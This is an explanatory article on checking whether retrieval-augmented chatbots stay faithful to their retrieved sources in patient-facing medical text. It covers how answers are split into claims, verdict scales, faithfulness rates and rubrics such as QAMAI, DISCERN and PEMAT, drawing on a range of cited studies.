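# Checking whether retrieval-augmented generation stays faithful to its sources in patient-facing medical text

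## What a faithfulness check compares

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software fetches passages from a collection of documents, and a language model uses them to answer a question. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* and tested it on an index of Wikipedia. Developers of health tools replace Wikipedia with clinical guidelines, hospital leaflets or drug fact sheets, hoping the model will give vetted advice rather than rely on what it learned in training. In a faithfulness check, a reviewer, often a clinician, compares one answer at a time with the passages the model received and judges whether they support what the answer states. The check does not assess whether the passages are correct or suit the patient who asked.

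### From question to answer

*Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Large Language Models for Postoperative Decision Support* (Prabha, Collaco and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical system, built at the Mayo Clinic in Florida for patients recovering from surgery. The team first assembled a knowledge base, the collection of documents the system can search, from about 360 pages of patient education material by the UK's National Health Service, academic medical centres and similar publishers. Software then split the text into passages of at most 2,048 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Neighbouring passages overlap by 128 tokens, so an instruction that crosses a cut is more likely to appear whole in one of them.

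Next came the search index. An embedding model turns a piece of text into a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The team ran every passage through such a model in advance. When a question arrives, the same model converts the question, and the system scores candidate passages:

score = 0.4 × similarity of meaning + 0.6 × overlap of words

Shared words get more weight because a term like "drain output" has a precise clinical meaning in surgical aftercare, and a passage on a related topic is not an adequate substitute. The twenty highest-scoring passages go into the prompt with the question, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash writes the answer. Twenty was a compromise, because the search occasionally missed a relevant instruction when it returned only ten passages, and a set of thirty sometimes included passages that repeated or contradicted one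 another.

Settings like these also determine how much a reviewer has to read. Twenty passages of up to 2,048 tokens can total about 41,000 tokens, or tens of pages, for a single question. By contrast, *MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) describes an assistant for nurse-midwives in Zanzibar that runs entirely on an Android device and gives its model only three passages per question. Those three come from a collection of 63,650 passages, cut from 87 guideline documents.

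A faithfulness check compares the answer only with the passages retrieved for that question. If the search misses a correct instruction on page 200 of the knowledge base and the answer includes it anyway, the instruction counts as unsupported. The model got it from somewhere other than the retrieved passages and may get it wrong next time.

Some tools skip the search. In *Use of Commercially Available Large Language Models to Generate Information Leaflets*, Hata, Oami and colleagues (2026) uploaded the relevant section of a clinical guideline and had several models paraphrase it into leaflets on post-intensive care syndrome (the physical, cognitive and psychological problems that can follow a stay in intensive care). A reviewer can make the same comparison there, using the uploaded section in place of the retrieved passages. However, the team ran the open-source models with a default context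 window of 2,048 tokens, and acknowledges that this may have cut off part of the guideline. Anyone checking those leaflets against the full section could be comparing them with text that the model never received.

### Patient-facing text and its readers

Patient-facing text is anything a patient or carer reads directly and may act on, such as chatbot answers, leaflets and discharge instructions. Discharge instructions tell a patient how to manage after leaving hospital, and their source is partly the patient's own record. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Discharge Instructions for Diabetic Kidney Disease*, DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the instructions from each patient's diagnosis and treatment plan. It was instructed not to invent conditions or treatments, and resident doctors reviewed every text before finalising it.

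A chatbot answer usually reaches its reader without that review. Anil, Maramba and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, describe people with long-term conditions relying on a model with no clinician as gatekeeper. Peng and Feng (2026), in *When fluency outpaces provenance*, give several reasons to doubt that readers could do the checking themselves. Patients may lack time, access to the databases, knowledge of the field, or fluency in the language of the source. A smooth paragraph can also mix retrieved statements with ones the model supplied, and the two look alike. Citations may even discourage checking, if readers take them as a sign that someone has already checked the answer.

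Opening the source does not solve the problem either. Specialists write most clinical guidelines, and Hata and colleagues observe that patients and families find them hard to follow, which is why plain-language versions are needed. Stress makes the guidelines even harder to follow. The introduction to *Retrieval-Augmented Generation Versus GPT-4o for Patient-Facing Gynecological Cancer Information* notes that a person's situation affects how well they take in health information, and that people with cancer often report being overloaded with it.

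Lay readers can still say whether a text seems faithful. In *ReLay*, Chan, Han and colleagues (2026) asked them to rate summaries of medical research this way, but labelled the result perceived faithfulness and measured actual faithfulness separately against the source. That seems right, because such ratings are evidence about readers' trust.

### Faithfulness, factual correctness and completeness

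Faithfulness is the degree to which an answer states only what its retrieved passages support. Many authors call it groundedness. Factual correctness is whether a statement is true by current medical knowledge, whatever the passages contain. Completeness is whether the answer contains everything the patient needs for that question. Imagine someone asking a hospital chatbot about a sore lower back:

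- The chatbot recommends a week in bed, in line with the outdated leaflet it retrieved. This is faithful and wrong, since doctors now advise staying active.
- The chatbot adds that most back pain eases within a few weeks. This is true, but no retrieved passage contains it, so it is unfaithful.
- The chatbot recommends gentle movement, in line with a current leaflet, and drops the leaflet's warning to seek emergency help for numbness around the genitals or loss of bladder control. Every statement is faithful and correct. The answer is incomplete, and it may be the most dangerous of the three.

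The distinction between faithfulness and truth comes from research on automatic summaries of news. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) defines a hallucination as any part of a summary that the source document does not support. It distinguishes intrinsic hallucinations, which misrepresent material in the source, from extrinsic ones, which add material the source does not contain. For example, a passage in Ren's knowledge base lists when to withhold or delay magnesium sulfate, a drug used in pregnancy for dangerously high blood pressure, and one of the conditions is a breathing rate below 16 breaths per minute. An answer that put the limit at 12 would contain an intrinsic hallucination. An answer that kept the 16 but added a condition missing from the passage would contain an extrinsic one, though the added condition might still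 be medically sound.

Maynez and colleagues called accurate additions "factual hallucinations". They favoured allowing them where they improve a summary, but noted that researchers had not agreed on this. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, also considered them useful as background for the reader.

The argument is weaker for medical text. If no source passage supports a statement, someone has to verify it from their own knowledge or a new search, which is slower than comparing two texts, and the patient is in no position to do it. An addition can also be plausible but false for the particular patient. *Quality, readability, and information fidelity*, a study of consent documents for cancer drugs, describes the main risk as a medically reasonable inference that the model presents as an established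 fact about the patient. Reviewers don't have to ban true additions, but they should record whether a statement is supported separately from whether it is true.

Completeness needs its own verdict because most faithfulness scores don't measure what an answer leaves out. They measure the fraction of the answer's claims that the passages support, where a claim is a single statement that a reviewer can check by itself. A model can therefore raise its score by saying less, since a reply that says only "see a doctor" contains almost nothing that could be wrong. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) makes this objection in general form and pairs the score with a second fraction, the share of the relevant facts that the answer covers.

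The second fraction requires a list of the relevant facts. The examples in that paper are motor racing and weather, where a complete list exists. In medicine, someone has to compile one. *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information* used the statements in a drug fact sheet as its list and counted how many of them each chatbot answer contained. This method is workable, but it doesn't penalize an answer for omitting a fact, such as a warning, that the sheet also omits.

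Published scores labelled "faithfulness" do not always respect these boundaries. Prabha and colleagues scored theirs against reference answers written by experts. Those answers came from the same materials as the knowledge base, so this comparison probably overlaps a good deal with a check against the retrieved passages, but an answer can match its passages and differ from the expert's version, or the reverse. The scoring instructions in *Investigating LLM Capabilities on Long Context Comprehension for Clinical Question Answering* (2025) go further and allow established medical knowledge as secondary support, so the remark about back pain easing in a few weeks would count as faithful.

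Zhao, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, found the same confusion when they reviewed health-care RAG studies. They classified each study by the procedure it described rather than by the label its authors had chosen. Anyone reading a faithfulness score should likewise first find out what the evaluators compared the answer with.

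### Three questions about a citation

Many RAG systems attach a citation to each statement, and readers tend to take it as a general assurance. Peng and Feng divide that assurance into three questions that can have different answers: whether the source exists, whether it supports the particular claim, and whether it is adequate for this person and what they intend to do. The distinction is conceptual, and their paper reports no data.

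Suppose a woman who is 30 weeks pregnant asks a chatbot about her back pain, and it suggests ibuprofen, citing a hospital's leaflet on back pain in adults. The leaflet is real and lists ibuprofen, so a reviewer who compares the answer with the leaflet will pass it. But a leaflet for adults in general is the wrong source for her, because doctors generally advise against ibuprofen so late in pregnancy.

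A faithfulness check answers only the second question. In a RAG system, the first question can often be answered by looking up the source. Ren, for instance, stores every passage with its source's name, a page number and an identifier, so a citation can be traced to a specific page of a file. The lookup fails when the model makes up a reference from memory. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025) used a separate category for statements based on such self-generated sources.

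The third question depends on the source's age, the kind of study or institution behind it, and the patients it covers, none of which the comparison checks. An outdated or promotional source fails on this question even when the generated answer follows it closely.

Checking a citation is narrower than checking a whole answer, because it compares a claim only with the passage cited for it. If the third retrieved passage supports a claim but the model cites the seventh, which doesn't, the claim is still faithful to the sources even though the citation is wrong.

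### Why retrieval does not guarantee faithfulness

A model given the right passages can still draw on what it learned in training. Lewis and colleagues designed RAG to combine a document index with what they called parametric memory, the knowledge stored in the model's internal numbers during training. Their system could give a correct answer even when no retrieved document contained it, and they counted this as an advantage over systems that only copy out text. It is an advantage for trivia questions, but in a faithfulness check it is a failure. The reviewer cannot see this failure from the answer alone, because a remembered sentence reads just like a retrieved one.

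Developers try to stop a model from answering from what it learned in training by instructing it not to. *A Conversational Agent for Providing Personalized Preexposure Prophylaxis (PrEP) Support* describes a chatbot about medication that prevents HIV infection. The chatbot was answering from what the paper calls inherent knowledge, so its developers rewrote several prompts to stress, with double asterisks, that it should use only the retrieved documents. Such an instruction may well help, but it cannot remove the knowledge, because the model needs much of it to read the passages and write a sentence.

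The other difficulty is that a patient-facing answer has to reword its source, and good rewording for lay readers adds things. *PlainQAFact* (You and Guo, 2025) calls these additions elaborative explanations, meaning the definitions, background and examples that a plain-language summary contains and the scientific abstract lacks. In one of its cases, the summary explains something about a bronchodilator, a drug that opens the airways, which the abstract never mentions. Chan and colleagues had readers score summaries for the background they supplied as well as for faithfulness, and a writer could easily raise the first score at the expense of the second. Simplifying carries risks even when nothing is added. For example, changing "the treatment may reduce the risk" to "the treatment reduces the risk" makes the sentence easier to read but also makes the claim stronger.

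You and Guo check explanations against medical textbooks and a clinical reference work as well as the abstract, but they check sentences that merely simplify against the abstract alone. This is sensible, but it means the combined score partly measures factual correctness. Before it starts, a panel of clinicians must likewise decide whether to count a harmless definition that appears in no passage as unsupported, give it a separate label, or have a colleague check whether it is true. Plain-language text contains many such sentences, so the decision can change the final score considerably.

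## Splitting an answer into claims and judging each one

If a reviewer gives a whole answer a single faithfulness score, others can't tell which sentences led to it. Careful reviewers therefore split the answer into claims and judge each one separately. The steps are simple enough to do in a spreadsheet, but several small choices can change the final score a lot.

Here is an invented example. A hospital chatbot answers questions from patients who have gone home after an operation, and one of them asks about washing and warning signs. The search retrieves a single passage from the ward's leaflet:

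> Shower after 48 hours. Pat the wound dry. Call the ward if your temperature exceeds 38°C or the wound leaks.

From this the model writes:

> You can shower after two days. Pat the wound dry with a clean towel. Do not take a bath for two weeks. Call the ward if your temperature goes above 38°C.

### Saving the material

Before judging an answer, the reviewer needs the answer itself, the patient's question, the retrieved passages exactly as the model received them, and the version or date of each source document. If the question was a follow-up, the reviewer also needs the earlier part of the conversation. Reviews often take place weeks later, when the ward may have replaced its leaflet, and the answer should be judged against the version that was retrieved at the time.

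Asking the question again does not recover a lost answer, because models vary their wording and content from one run to the next. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had fourteen models answer 222 synthetic questions from four guidelines on heart disease prevention, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes, and attach word-for-word quotations to their claims. The team then repeated this twice with identical settings. The share of Claude Opus 5's claims with fully supporting quotations was 37.1% in the first round, then 43.4% and 43.2%. The team ran the search once and gave every model the same saved sections, so differences between models could not come from the search.

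### Finding the claims

The next step is to split the answer into claims. In the wound-care example each sentence makes one claim, but sentences in real answers often make several. In *MedAgent-R1*, a paper about training a medical search agent, Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) gave physicians written rules for listing the claims a good answer should contain. The same rules work for splitting an answer. Each claim states one medical fact, makes sense by itself, and names the drug, condition or lab value concerned. Under these rules, a sentence stating that metformin (a diabetes drug) is the first choice and lowers average blood sugar by a certain amount becomes two claims.

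A claim needs some rewriting to be understandable by itself. "Take it with food" becomes "Take metformin with food" if the conversation makes clear that "it" is metformin. A bare "No" can also contain a claim. If a patient on warfarin asks whether ibuprofen is safe to take and the answer is "No", the reviewer should write out the claim as "People on warfarin should not take ibuprofen".

The reviewer drops sentences that contain nothing to check. Zhang and colleagues used a language model for this, with instructions to exclude common knowledge, signposting, conversational filler, questions, sentence fragments and refusals to answer. If it was unclear whether to exclude a complete statement, the model was told to lean towards keeping it. This default suits patient-facing text, where medical claims can look like filler. The reviewer can drop "I'm sorry you're in pain" but not "that's perfectly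 normal", which is a clinical judgement that may lead a patient to stay at home.

This filtering is worth reporting because it sets the denominator of the faithfulness rate. In the same study, GPT-5 mini wrote 574 sentences, of which 568 counted as claims. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 792, of which only 345 counted, largely because it put quotations inside its sentences and little of its own text was left once the software had removed them. Refusals need a separate count because an answer that consists of "I couldn't find guidance on this" has no claims and therefore no faithfulness rate.

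### The "according to this source" test

The reviewer now compares each claim with the passages. The most widely useful definition of support comes from Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. They call a statement "attributable to identified sources" if it passes this test:

A claim *s* is attributable to a set of passages *P* if a typical reader would agree, with a chosen level of confidence, that "according to *P*, *s*".

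The reader must interpret the statement *s* as of a particular time, because the meaning of a phrase like "the current vaccine" changes from year to year. The source *P* can include several passages, so one may supply the dose and another the age limit. The definition covers only statements, and patient leaflets consist largely of commands, but a command is easy to rewrite as a statement. For example, "Pat the wound dry" becomes "According to the leaflet, you should pat the wound dry."

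Rashkin and colleagues had annotators judge each output in two stages. Annotators first read the output without the source and decided whether they could understand all of it. They then saw the source and decided whether it supported everything in the output. The team found it crucial to hide the source at first, because people who can see it tend to excuse vague wording and use the source to work out what it means, which a patient who has only the chatbot's answer can't do.

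For the second stage, annotators were told to apply the test strictly and assume nothing beyond the text. They were to ignore whether the source was correct and consider whether, if they had written it themselves, they would accept the output as an accurate account of it. If a document gives only 1904 as the opening date of the New York subway, an answer of "late 1904" fails. An output also fails if its wording is misleading or it lacks important context. In the wound-care example, "Call the ward if your temperature goes above 38°C" passes because the leaflet contains that instruction. Adding "only" before "if" would make it fail, because the leaflet gives a second reason to call.

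Nine full-time annotators applied the test to answers, news summaries and descriptions of tables. After training, pairs of annotators gave the same verdict on 88% to 92% of items, depending on the task. The language models in that study are long out of date, but its result for human-written summaries is still a useful warning. Only 54% of the summaries published with news articles were fully attributable to those articles, against 87% to 99% for the three summarization models. The journalists had probably used background knowledge. A hospital comparing a chatbot with leaflets written by its own staff should run the same check on both, since the leaflets may score poorly for the same reason.

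The annotators could also set an item aside if they needed expert knowledge to understand its source, such as a table of enzyme reactions. Many clinical guidelines would also require expert knowledge, so faithfulness checks in medicine usually need clinicians, who understand the passages but also know a great deal that the passages don't contain.

### Verdicts and rates

Rashkin and colleagues asked a yes-or-no question, so an answer with one unsupported detail got the same verdict as a complete fabrication. Zhang and colleagues used four verdicts, which apply equally well to retrieved passages:

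- Full support: the source backs every point in the claim.
- Partial support: it backs at least one point but not all of them.
- No support: it backs none of them.
- Contradiction: it conflicts with at least one point.

One of Claude Opus 5's claims is an example of partial support. The model advised counselling a pregnant woman about taking 81 mg of aspirin daily from 12 weeks of pregnancy to reduce her risk of pre-eclampsia. The quotation it attached supported the drug, the dose and the purpose, but did not include the starting week.

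Two further rules settle many disagreements. First, a claim counts as contradicted if the source contradicts any part of it, even if three other details are correct. Second, if a reviewer cannot choose between two verdicts, the claim gets the lower one. The model judge in that study also had to copy out the supporting words before giving its verdict. Human reviewers would benefit from doing the same, because a reviewer who can't find any words to copy has probably been relying on memory.

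The example then looks like this:

| Claim in the answer | Matching words in the passage | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Shower after two days | "Shower after 48 hours" | Full |
| Pat the wound dry with a clean towel | "Pat the wound dry", with no mention of a towel | Partial |
| No baths for two weeks | None | No support |
| Call the ward if your temperature goes above 38°C | "Call the ward if your temperature exceeds 38°C" | Full |

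Two rates summarize the verdicts:

strict rate = fully supported claims ÷ all claims = 2 ÷ 4 = 50%

lenient rate = (fully + partially supported claims) ÷ all claims = 3 ÷ 4 = 75%

The answer also left out the leaflet's instruction to call if the wound leaks. This may be its most serious fault, since a leaking wound can be a sign of infection. But it changes neither figure, because an omission affects completeness rather than faithfulness.

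The rates also give every claim the same weight. If the model had put the fever threshold at 39°C, the passage would contradict the last claim and the rates would fall to 25% and 50%. They would fall by the same amount if the model had replaced that claim with unsupported advice to wear loose clothing. Contradictions therefore need a separate count alongside the rates. Zhang and colleagues found only two among 7,049 claims with valid quotations, but the models they tested chose their own quotations, and a model will seldom choose one that conflicts with what it has just written. Comparing the claims with all the retrieved passages could well reveal more contradictions.

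Other schemes classify claims differently. In *VeriFact* (2025), clinicians compared statements with a patient's health record and labelled each one supported, not supported or not addressed, with no category for partial support. *CLATTER* (2025) has a model divide a claim into small components and treats the claim as unsupported if the document contradicts or fails to address even one of them. The advice about the clean towel would count as unsupported under that rule. The strict rate would remain at 50%, but there would be no separate lenient rate. Two studies can therefore publish different figures based on the same facts.

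### Whole answers, sentences or atomic facts

The size of the unit matters at least as much as the labels, even when the patient gets the same advice. Suppose the chatbot had given its advice in two sentences, with showering and drying in the first, and baths and fever in the second. Each sentence would contain something supported and something unsupported. If the reviewer judged whole sentences, the strict rate would be 0% and the lenient rate 100%. If the reviewer instead split the original answer further, so that "pat the wound dry" and "use a clean towel" were separate claims, the passage would support three of the five claims and both rates would be 60%.

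#### Whole answers

Rashkin and colleagues judged whole outputs because two sentences can each be faithful and still mislead together, for example by presenting events in the wrong order. A leaflet that gives two correct steps in the wrong order could lead a patient to remove a dressing before washing their hands.

The disadvantage is that the verdict depends heavily on the answer's length. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of full support, an answer with five claims has a 77% chance of being entirely supported (0.95⁵), and an answer with twenty claims has a 36% chance. A chatbot that writes longer answers will look much worse even if its individual claims are just as reliable.

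Judging an answer only as a whole also gives little information about what went wrong. In *Benchmarking publicly accessible large language models for English-language patient-facing acute pancreatitis information*, Jiang, Sun and Chen (2026) had two gastroenterologists review 120 answers from GPT-5.4 Thinking, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2, Grok 4.3 and Qwen3.6-Max-Preview. The reviewers found factual inaccuracies in 16 answers and clinical hallucinations in 16. These counts do not distinguish an answer with one bad sentence from one with ten. They also do not measure faithfulness, because the reviewers had no retrieved passages to compare the answers with, and their definition of hallucination covered both unsupported certainty and disagreement with guidelines.

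#### Sentences

Sentences are convenient units to judge because software can find them and reviewers can read them in context. But a long sentence contains more that needs support, so it is harder to support fully. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, Claude Opus 5's quotations fully supported 59.3% of its claims of fewer than 25 words and 28.1% of those with 35 words or more. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 81.0% and 72.1%. A sentence-level score therefore depends partly on where a model ends its sentences, although GPT-5.4 did better than Claude Opus 5 at every length.

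#### Atomic facts

An atomic fact is the smallest statement that someone can check. *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026) gives its model an example in which one sentence about a dense consolidation (an area of lung filled with fluid or other material) in the left lower lobe is split into five facts. If a summary put the consolidation in the right lung, three of the five facts would still be correct, so it would score 60% even though it would direct the doctor to the wrong lung. The splitting also introduces a mistake. The last fact places the consolidation in the lower portion of "the left lobe", but the left lung has two lobes, and the original sentence meant the lower one.

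Smaller units seem to make agreement easier. In *VeriFact*, clinicians agreed on 88.5% of atomic claims and 84.7% of sentences when a language model had written the text, and on 73.3% and 66.6% when humans had written it. These differences may partly overstate the benefit of splitting, because it produces many trivial facts that everyone accepts. The clinicians in that study disagreed mostly about statements that at least one of them had not accepted as supported.

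Iqbal, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) make the best case against atomic facts in medicine in *MedSNIP*. A lab value means little without its reference range, and advice can become dangerous without its condition. Splitting "A because B" into two claims can also hide an error, since A and B may both be true while the "because" is wrong. The team regrouped 5,755 atomic facts from 276 medical answers into 2,524 larger "snippets". They merged lists of properties of one subject, chains of cause or condition, and conclusions with the findings behind them, but kept self-contained facts and changes of topic separate. Language models detected false snippets as well as or better than false atomic facts, and the largest gain among the merged types was on chains of cause or condition. The models had no retrieved passages to compare with in the main test, so this is evidence about checking truth, but the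 argument about lost conditions still applies to faithfulness.

Their rule for isolated false facts is harder to apply to new answers. It keeps each one separate so that the true facts around it do not conceal it. The annotators could follow it because they had already seen physicians' true-or-false labels for every fact, but a reviewer splitting a new answer does not yet know which facts are false. This matters most for lists, where one invented side effect may sit among seven real ones.

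For patient-facing text, a reasonable compromise is one instruction or one fact per claim, with its dose, threshold, time limit and conditions attached. "Call the ward if your temperature goes above 38°C" stays whole, because neither "call the ward" nor "38°C" is useful alone. A list of side effects becomes one claim per side effect. Reviewers should agree on the split before judging any claim. Otherwise their scores can differ simply because they split the answer differently. After judging the claims, they should also read the whole answer once to catch claims that are misleading in combination.

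### Rules for borderline claims

Even after reviewers agree on the unit to judge, they will meet claims that the labels don't clearly cover. A panel saves a lot of time by first writing down its rules and testing them on a few answers. During a pilot, Rashkin and colleagues made their annotators justify every verdict in writing, then used the justifications to find common errors and revise the instructions.

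#### Common knowledge

A reviewer needs some everyday knowledge to read a passage, such as that a ward is part of a hospital, and using it is harmless. Common knowledge that the answer itself adds, such as that rest helps recovery, is harder to judge. A workable rule is to leave such a sentence out of the claims to be checked only if no patient would act differently because of it. This rule excludes "Recovering from surgery can be tiring" but keeps "Most people are back at work within two weeks", which needs a supporting passage however familiar it sounds to a surgeon.

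#### Facts from the patient's question

Zhang and colleagues told their model judge to use the question as context and never as evidence. Suppose a man mentions in his question that he has diabetes, and the answer tells him to check his feet every day because of it. If the passage recommends daily foot checks for people with diabetes, it fully supports the claim. The passage can't be expected to contain his diagnosis, so the reviewer should not mark the claim down for that.

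The second half of the rule matters when the patient is mistaken. If someone writes "since antibiotics cure colds, which one should I ask for?" and the answer repeats the premise, the claim that antibiotics cure colds still needs a passage that supports it, even though the patient already believes it.

#### Plain-language paraphrase

Replacing "pyrexia" with "fever" doesn't change the meaning, and a check that penalized it would discourage good patient information. A useful test is whether the leaflet's writer would accept the new wording. Replacing "48 hours" with "two days" barely passes, because a patient who had surgery on Monday evening might take "two days" to mean Wednesday morning, about 36 hours later. A panel could reasonably require numbers and times to match the source exactly.

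Reviewers can also disagree about names. When Rashkin and colleagues compared their annotators with two experts, many disagreements about answers to questions arose because the document and the answer named a person differently, and the experts were stricter. Medical text raises the same problem because a drug can have a generic name and several brand names. A reviewer who accepts "Tylenol" for "paracetamol" is using outside knowledge, but anyone can look it up, and the panel can allow it by specifying a reference list. A claim worded more strongly than its source, such as "must" for "may consider", overstates the source and counts as partially supported at best.

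#### One-step inference

Some claims follow from a passage without appearing in it. If a leaflet allows two 500 mg tablets up to four times a day, an answer that gives the daily maximum as 4,000 mg should count as fully supported, because it requires only simple multiplication. Likewise, if a patient reports a temperature of 38.6°C and the passage sets 38°C as the threshold for calling the ward, "call the ward now" is supported.

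Other inferences need medical knowledge, and clinicians seem to accept more of these than models do. To test GPT-5.5 as a model judge, Chen and colleagues took 300 claims with citations from two versions of their search agent, both built on the small open model Qwen2.5-7B. They deliberately included many claims that GPT-5.5 had rejected. Two physicians then judged independently whether the cited text supported each claim, and they agreed with GPT-5.5 on 91.3% of claims. The disagreements were concentrated in borderline cases, where the cited text gave partial support and the claim required one step of medical inference. Physicians accepted 82% of these inferences and GPT-5.5 accepted 68%. The size of this gap is uncertain because Chen and colleagues do not give the number of borderline cases in their account of the check.

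The paper's example is the claim that a patient with an eGFR of 72 needs no dose adjustment. (The eGFR is an estimate of how well the kidneys filter blood, and lower is worse.) The cited text advises against the drug below an eGFR of 30. This doesn't establish the claim, even though 72 is far above 30, because patients above the limit might still need a reduced dose. The paper's annotation guide mentions a drug with such a rule, the blood thinner rivaroxaban, which needs a lower dose over a range of moderately reduced kidney function. A physician who accepts the claim may be filling the gap from knowledge of the drug.

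The claim may well be true. In a case study elsewhere in the paper, the agent retrieves a fuller label for the diabetes drug empagliflozin, which states that no dose adjustment is needed above an eGFR of 30. That sentence would directly and fully support the claim. But when the passage doesn't include it, a reviewer who accepts the claim is judging factual correctness and recording it as faithfulness.

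The acceptance rates alone can't show whether the physicians were wrong or GPT-5.5 was too literal. A panel could investigate by replacing the drug's name with an invented one in both the passage and the claim, then asking a second clinician for a verdict. If clinicians accept the inference for empagliflozin but reject it for the invented drug, they were using their own knowledge to supply what the passage left out.

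Until someone runs such a test, the safer rule is to accept an inference only when it needs nothing beyond the passage, the patient's question and simple arithmetic. The panel can give claims that need a clinical step their own label, such as "follows with medical knowledge", and calculate its rates with and without them. Readers can then see how much of the score depends on what the reviewers already knew. The same written rules can help anyone who automates the procedure, as a fact-checking system from Munich does.

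## Rating scales and rubrics for whole answers

Splitting answers into claims is slow, so many clinician studies have reviewers read each answer whole and score it on a few scales, usually from 1 to 5. This takes minutes per answer, and the scores are easy to average and compare. However, raters can complete most of the popular questionnaires without reading the retrieved passages, in which case they can't tell whether the answer is faithful to them.

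### QAMAI, DISCERN and PEMAT

Vaira, Lechien and colleagues (2024), in *Validation of the Quality Analysis of Medical Artificial Intelligence (QAMAI) tool*, presented a questionnaire made specifically for chatbot answers. The rater gives each of six statements a score from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

- Accuracy: the information is accurate and up to date.
- Clarity: the language and terminology are clear.
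- Relevance: the information directly answers the question.
- Completeness: the answer covers all aspects of the question, including areas of uncertainty.
- Provision of sources and references: the answer gives reliable sources to support its information.
- Usefulness: the answer meets the user's health information needs.

The six scores add up to a total between 6 and 30. A total of 18 to 23 counts as good quality, 24 to 29 as very good and 30 as excellent.

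None of the statements mentions retrieved passages. Raters judge accuracy from their own medical knowledge, so the accuracy item measures factual correctness. The sources item comes closest to measuring faithfulness, but a rater can agree with it after seeing the name of a reputable organization, without opening the document. An answer can therefore score high even if its references are real and reputable but don't support it.

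The total can also hide a complete failure on one item. An answer that scores 1 for accuracy and 5 on every other item totals 26, which is "very good", and an accurate answer with no references can get the same total.

The validation data are another reason to look at the sources item separately. In that study, 27 head and neck surgeons scored 30 answers that ChatGPT had written with GPT-4 in May 2023. The team used factor analysis to test whether scores on different items rose and fell together, as if they reflected one underlying quality. They largely did, but the sources item fitted this pattern worst, with a loading of 0.449. The square of the loading is the share of an item's variation that the common quality explains, which was about 20% for sources, compared with 55% for accuracy and 73% for usefulness. Whether an answer shows its references is therefore a weak guide to how clinicians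 rate the rest of it.

QAMAI is adapted from a shortened form of *DISCERN*, a 1997 University of Oxford questionnaire for assessing written information about treatment choices. DISCERN has 16 questions, each scored from 1 to 5. Eight concern the publication's reliability, seven concern what it tells readers about treatments, and the last is an overall rating. Question 4 is about whether the sources are clear. A score of 5 requires references for the main claims and a way for the reader to check them, such as a bibliography. Question 5 is about the dates of those sources.

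A publication can score well on both questions by showing its sources, whether or not they support the text. The University of Oxford designed DISCERN for use without specialist knowledge or other publications, and states that the tool can't assess the accuracy of the underlying evidence because that would require checking other sources. An answer with an invented but plausible, dated reference for every claim could get full marks on both questions.

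DISCERN is more useful for finding omissions. It has questions on the risks of each treatment, areas of uncertainty and what would happen without treatment. An answer that leaves out side effects loses points even if the retrieved passages left them out too, an omission that a check against the passages alone would miss. But DISCERN suits a leaflet comparing treatments much better than a short reply about when to shower after an operation.

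The Patient Education Materials Assessment Tool (PEMAT) measures usability. *What Is the PEMAT?*, a guide from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), describes a version for printed material with 17 items on understandability and 7 on actionability, meaning whether readers can identify what they should do. The guide states that PEMAT does not assess accuracy or comprehensiveness. In the wound-care example, the chatbot's unsupported instruction to avoid baths for two weeks could well raise the PEMAT score because it is short, clear and easy to follow.

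Some researchers combine these general tools. *Cross-linguistic differences in responses to patient queries on osteonecrosis* used QAMAI and DISCERN with two other questionnaires. *Comparative evaluation of ChatGPT, DeepSeek, and Doubao responses to patient questions* paired QAMAI with EQIP, which has 20 items that raters mark "yes", "partly" or "no". Using several tools gives a fuller account of an answer's general quality, but the answer still needs to be compared with the retrieved passages.

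### What retrieval adds to a QAMAI score

A team of London clinicians and nursing researchers used QAMAI to test whether retrieval improves answers about gynaecological cancer. For *Retrieval-Augmented Generation Versus GPT-4o for Patient-Facing Gynecological Cancer Information* (April 2026), they compiled 17 common questions and had GPT-4o answer each one twice, once without retrieval on the ordinary ChatGPT website and once through OpenAI's API with passages from two UK charities, Macmillan Cancer Support and The Eve Appeal. The prompts were the same, but the team could not control the website's sampling settings, so the two versions may have differed in more than retrieval.

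Seven clinical nurse specialists, with a median of 20 years' experience since registration, scored eight of the 17 pairs. Pilot testing had shown that this was the most they could manage in an hour. All seven scored the same eight pairs, in random order and without being told which version was which. Their average scores were:

| QAMAI domain | Without retrieval | With retrieval | Difference | P value |
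|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 3.98 | 4.14 | 0.16 | .11 |
| Clarity | 4.02 | 4.16 | 0.14 | .06 |
| Relevance | 4.09 | 4.11 | 0.02 | .78 |
| Completeness | 3.84 | 3.88 | 0.04 | .58 |
| Sources and references | 1.80 | 3.98 | 2.18 | .03 |
| Usefulness | 3.80 | 3.96 | 0.16 | .17 |
| Total (out of 30) | 21.54 | 24.23 | 2.69 | .01 |

The total rose by 2.69 points, which moved the average from "good" to "very good". The sources domain accounted for 2.18 of those points, or 81%. The other five domains together added about half a point out of a possible 25, and none of them differed significantly.

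Retrieval may still affect accuracy. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in accuracy runs from −0.05 to 0.37, so the data are compatible with a very slight loss or a modest gain. The nurses also rated GPT-4o's accuracy at almost 4 without retrieval, which left limited room for improvement.

The result provides even less evidence about faithfulness. The nurses rated the retrieval version's references as better, but no QAMAI item required them to compare its statements with the charities' text. The paper warns of references that don't support the accompanying statements, and leaves open whether high rubric scores and source attribution are sufficient safeguards. The nurses' agreement on the total scores was moderate. A model judge also preferred the retrieval version, whose answers were longer and harder to read.

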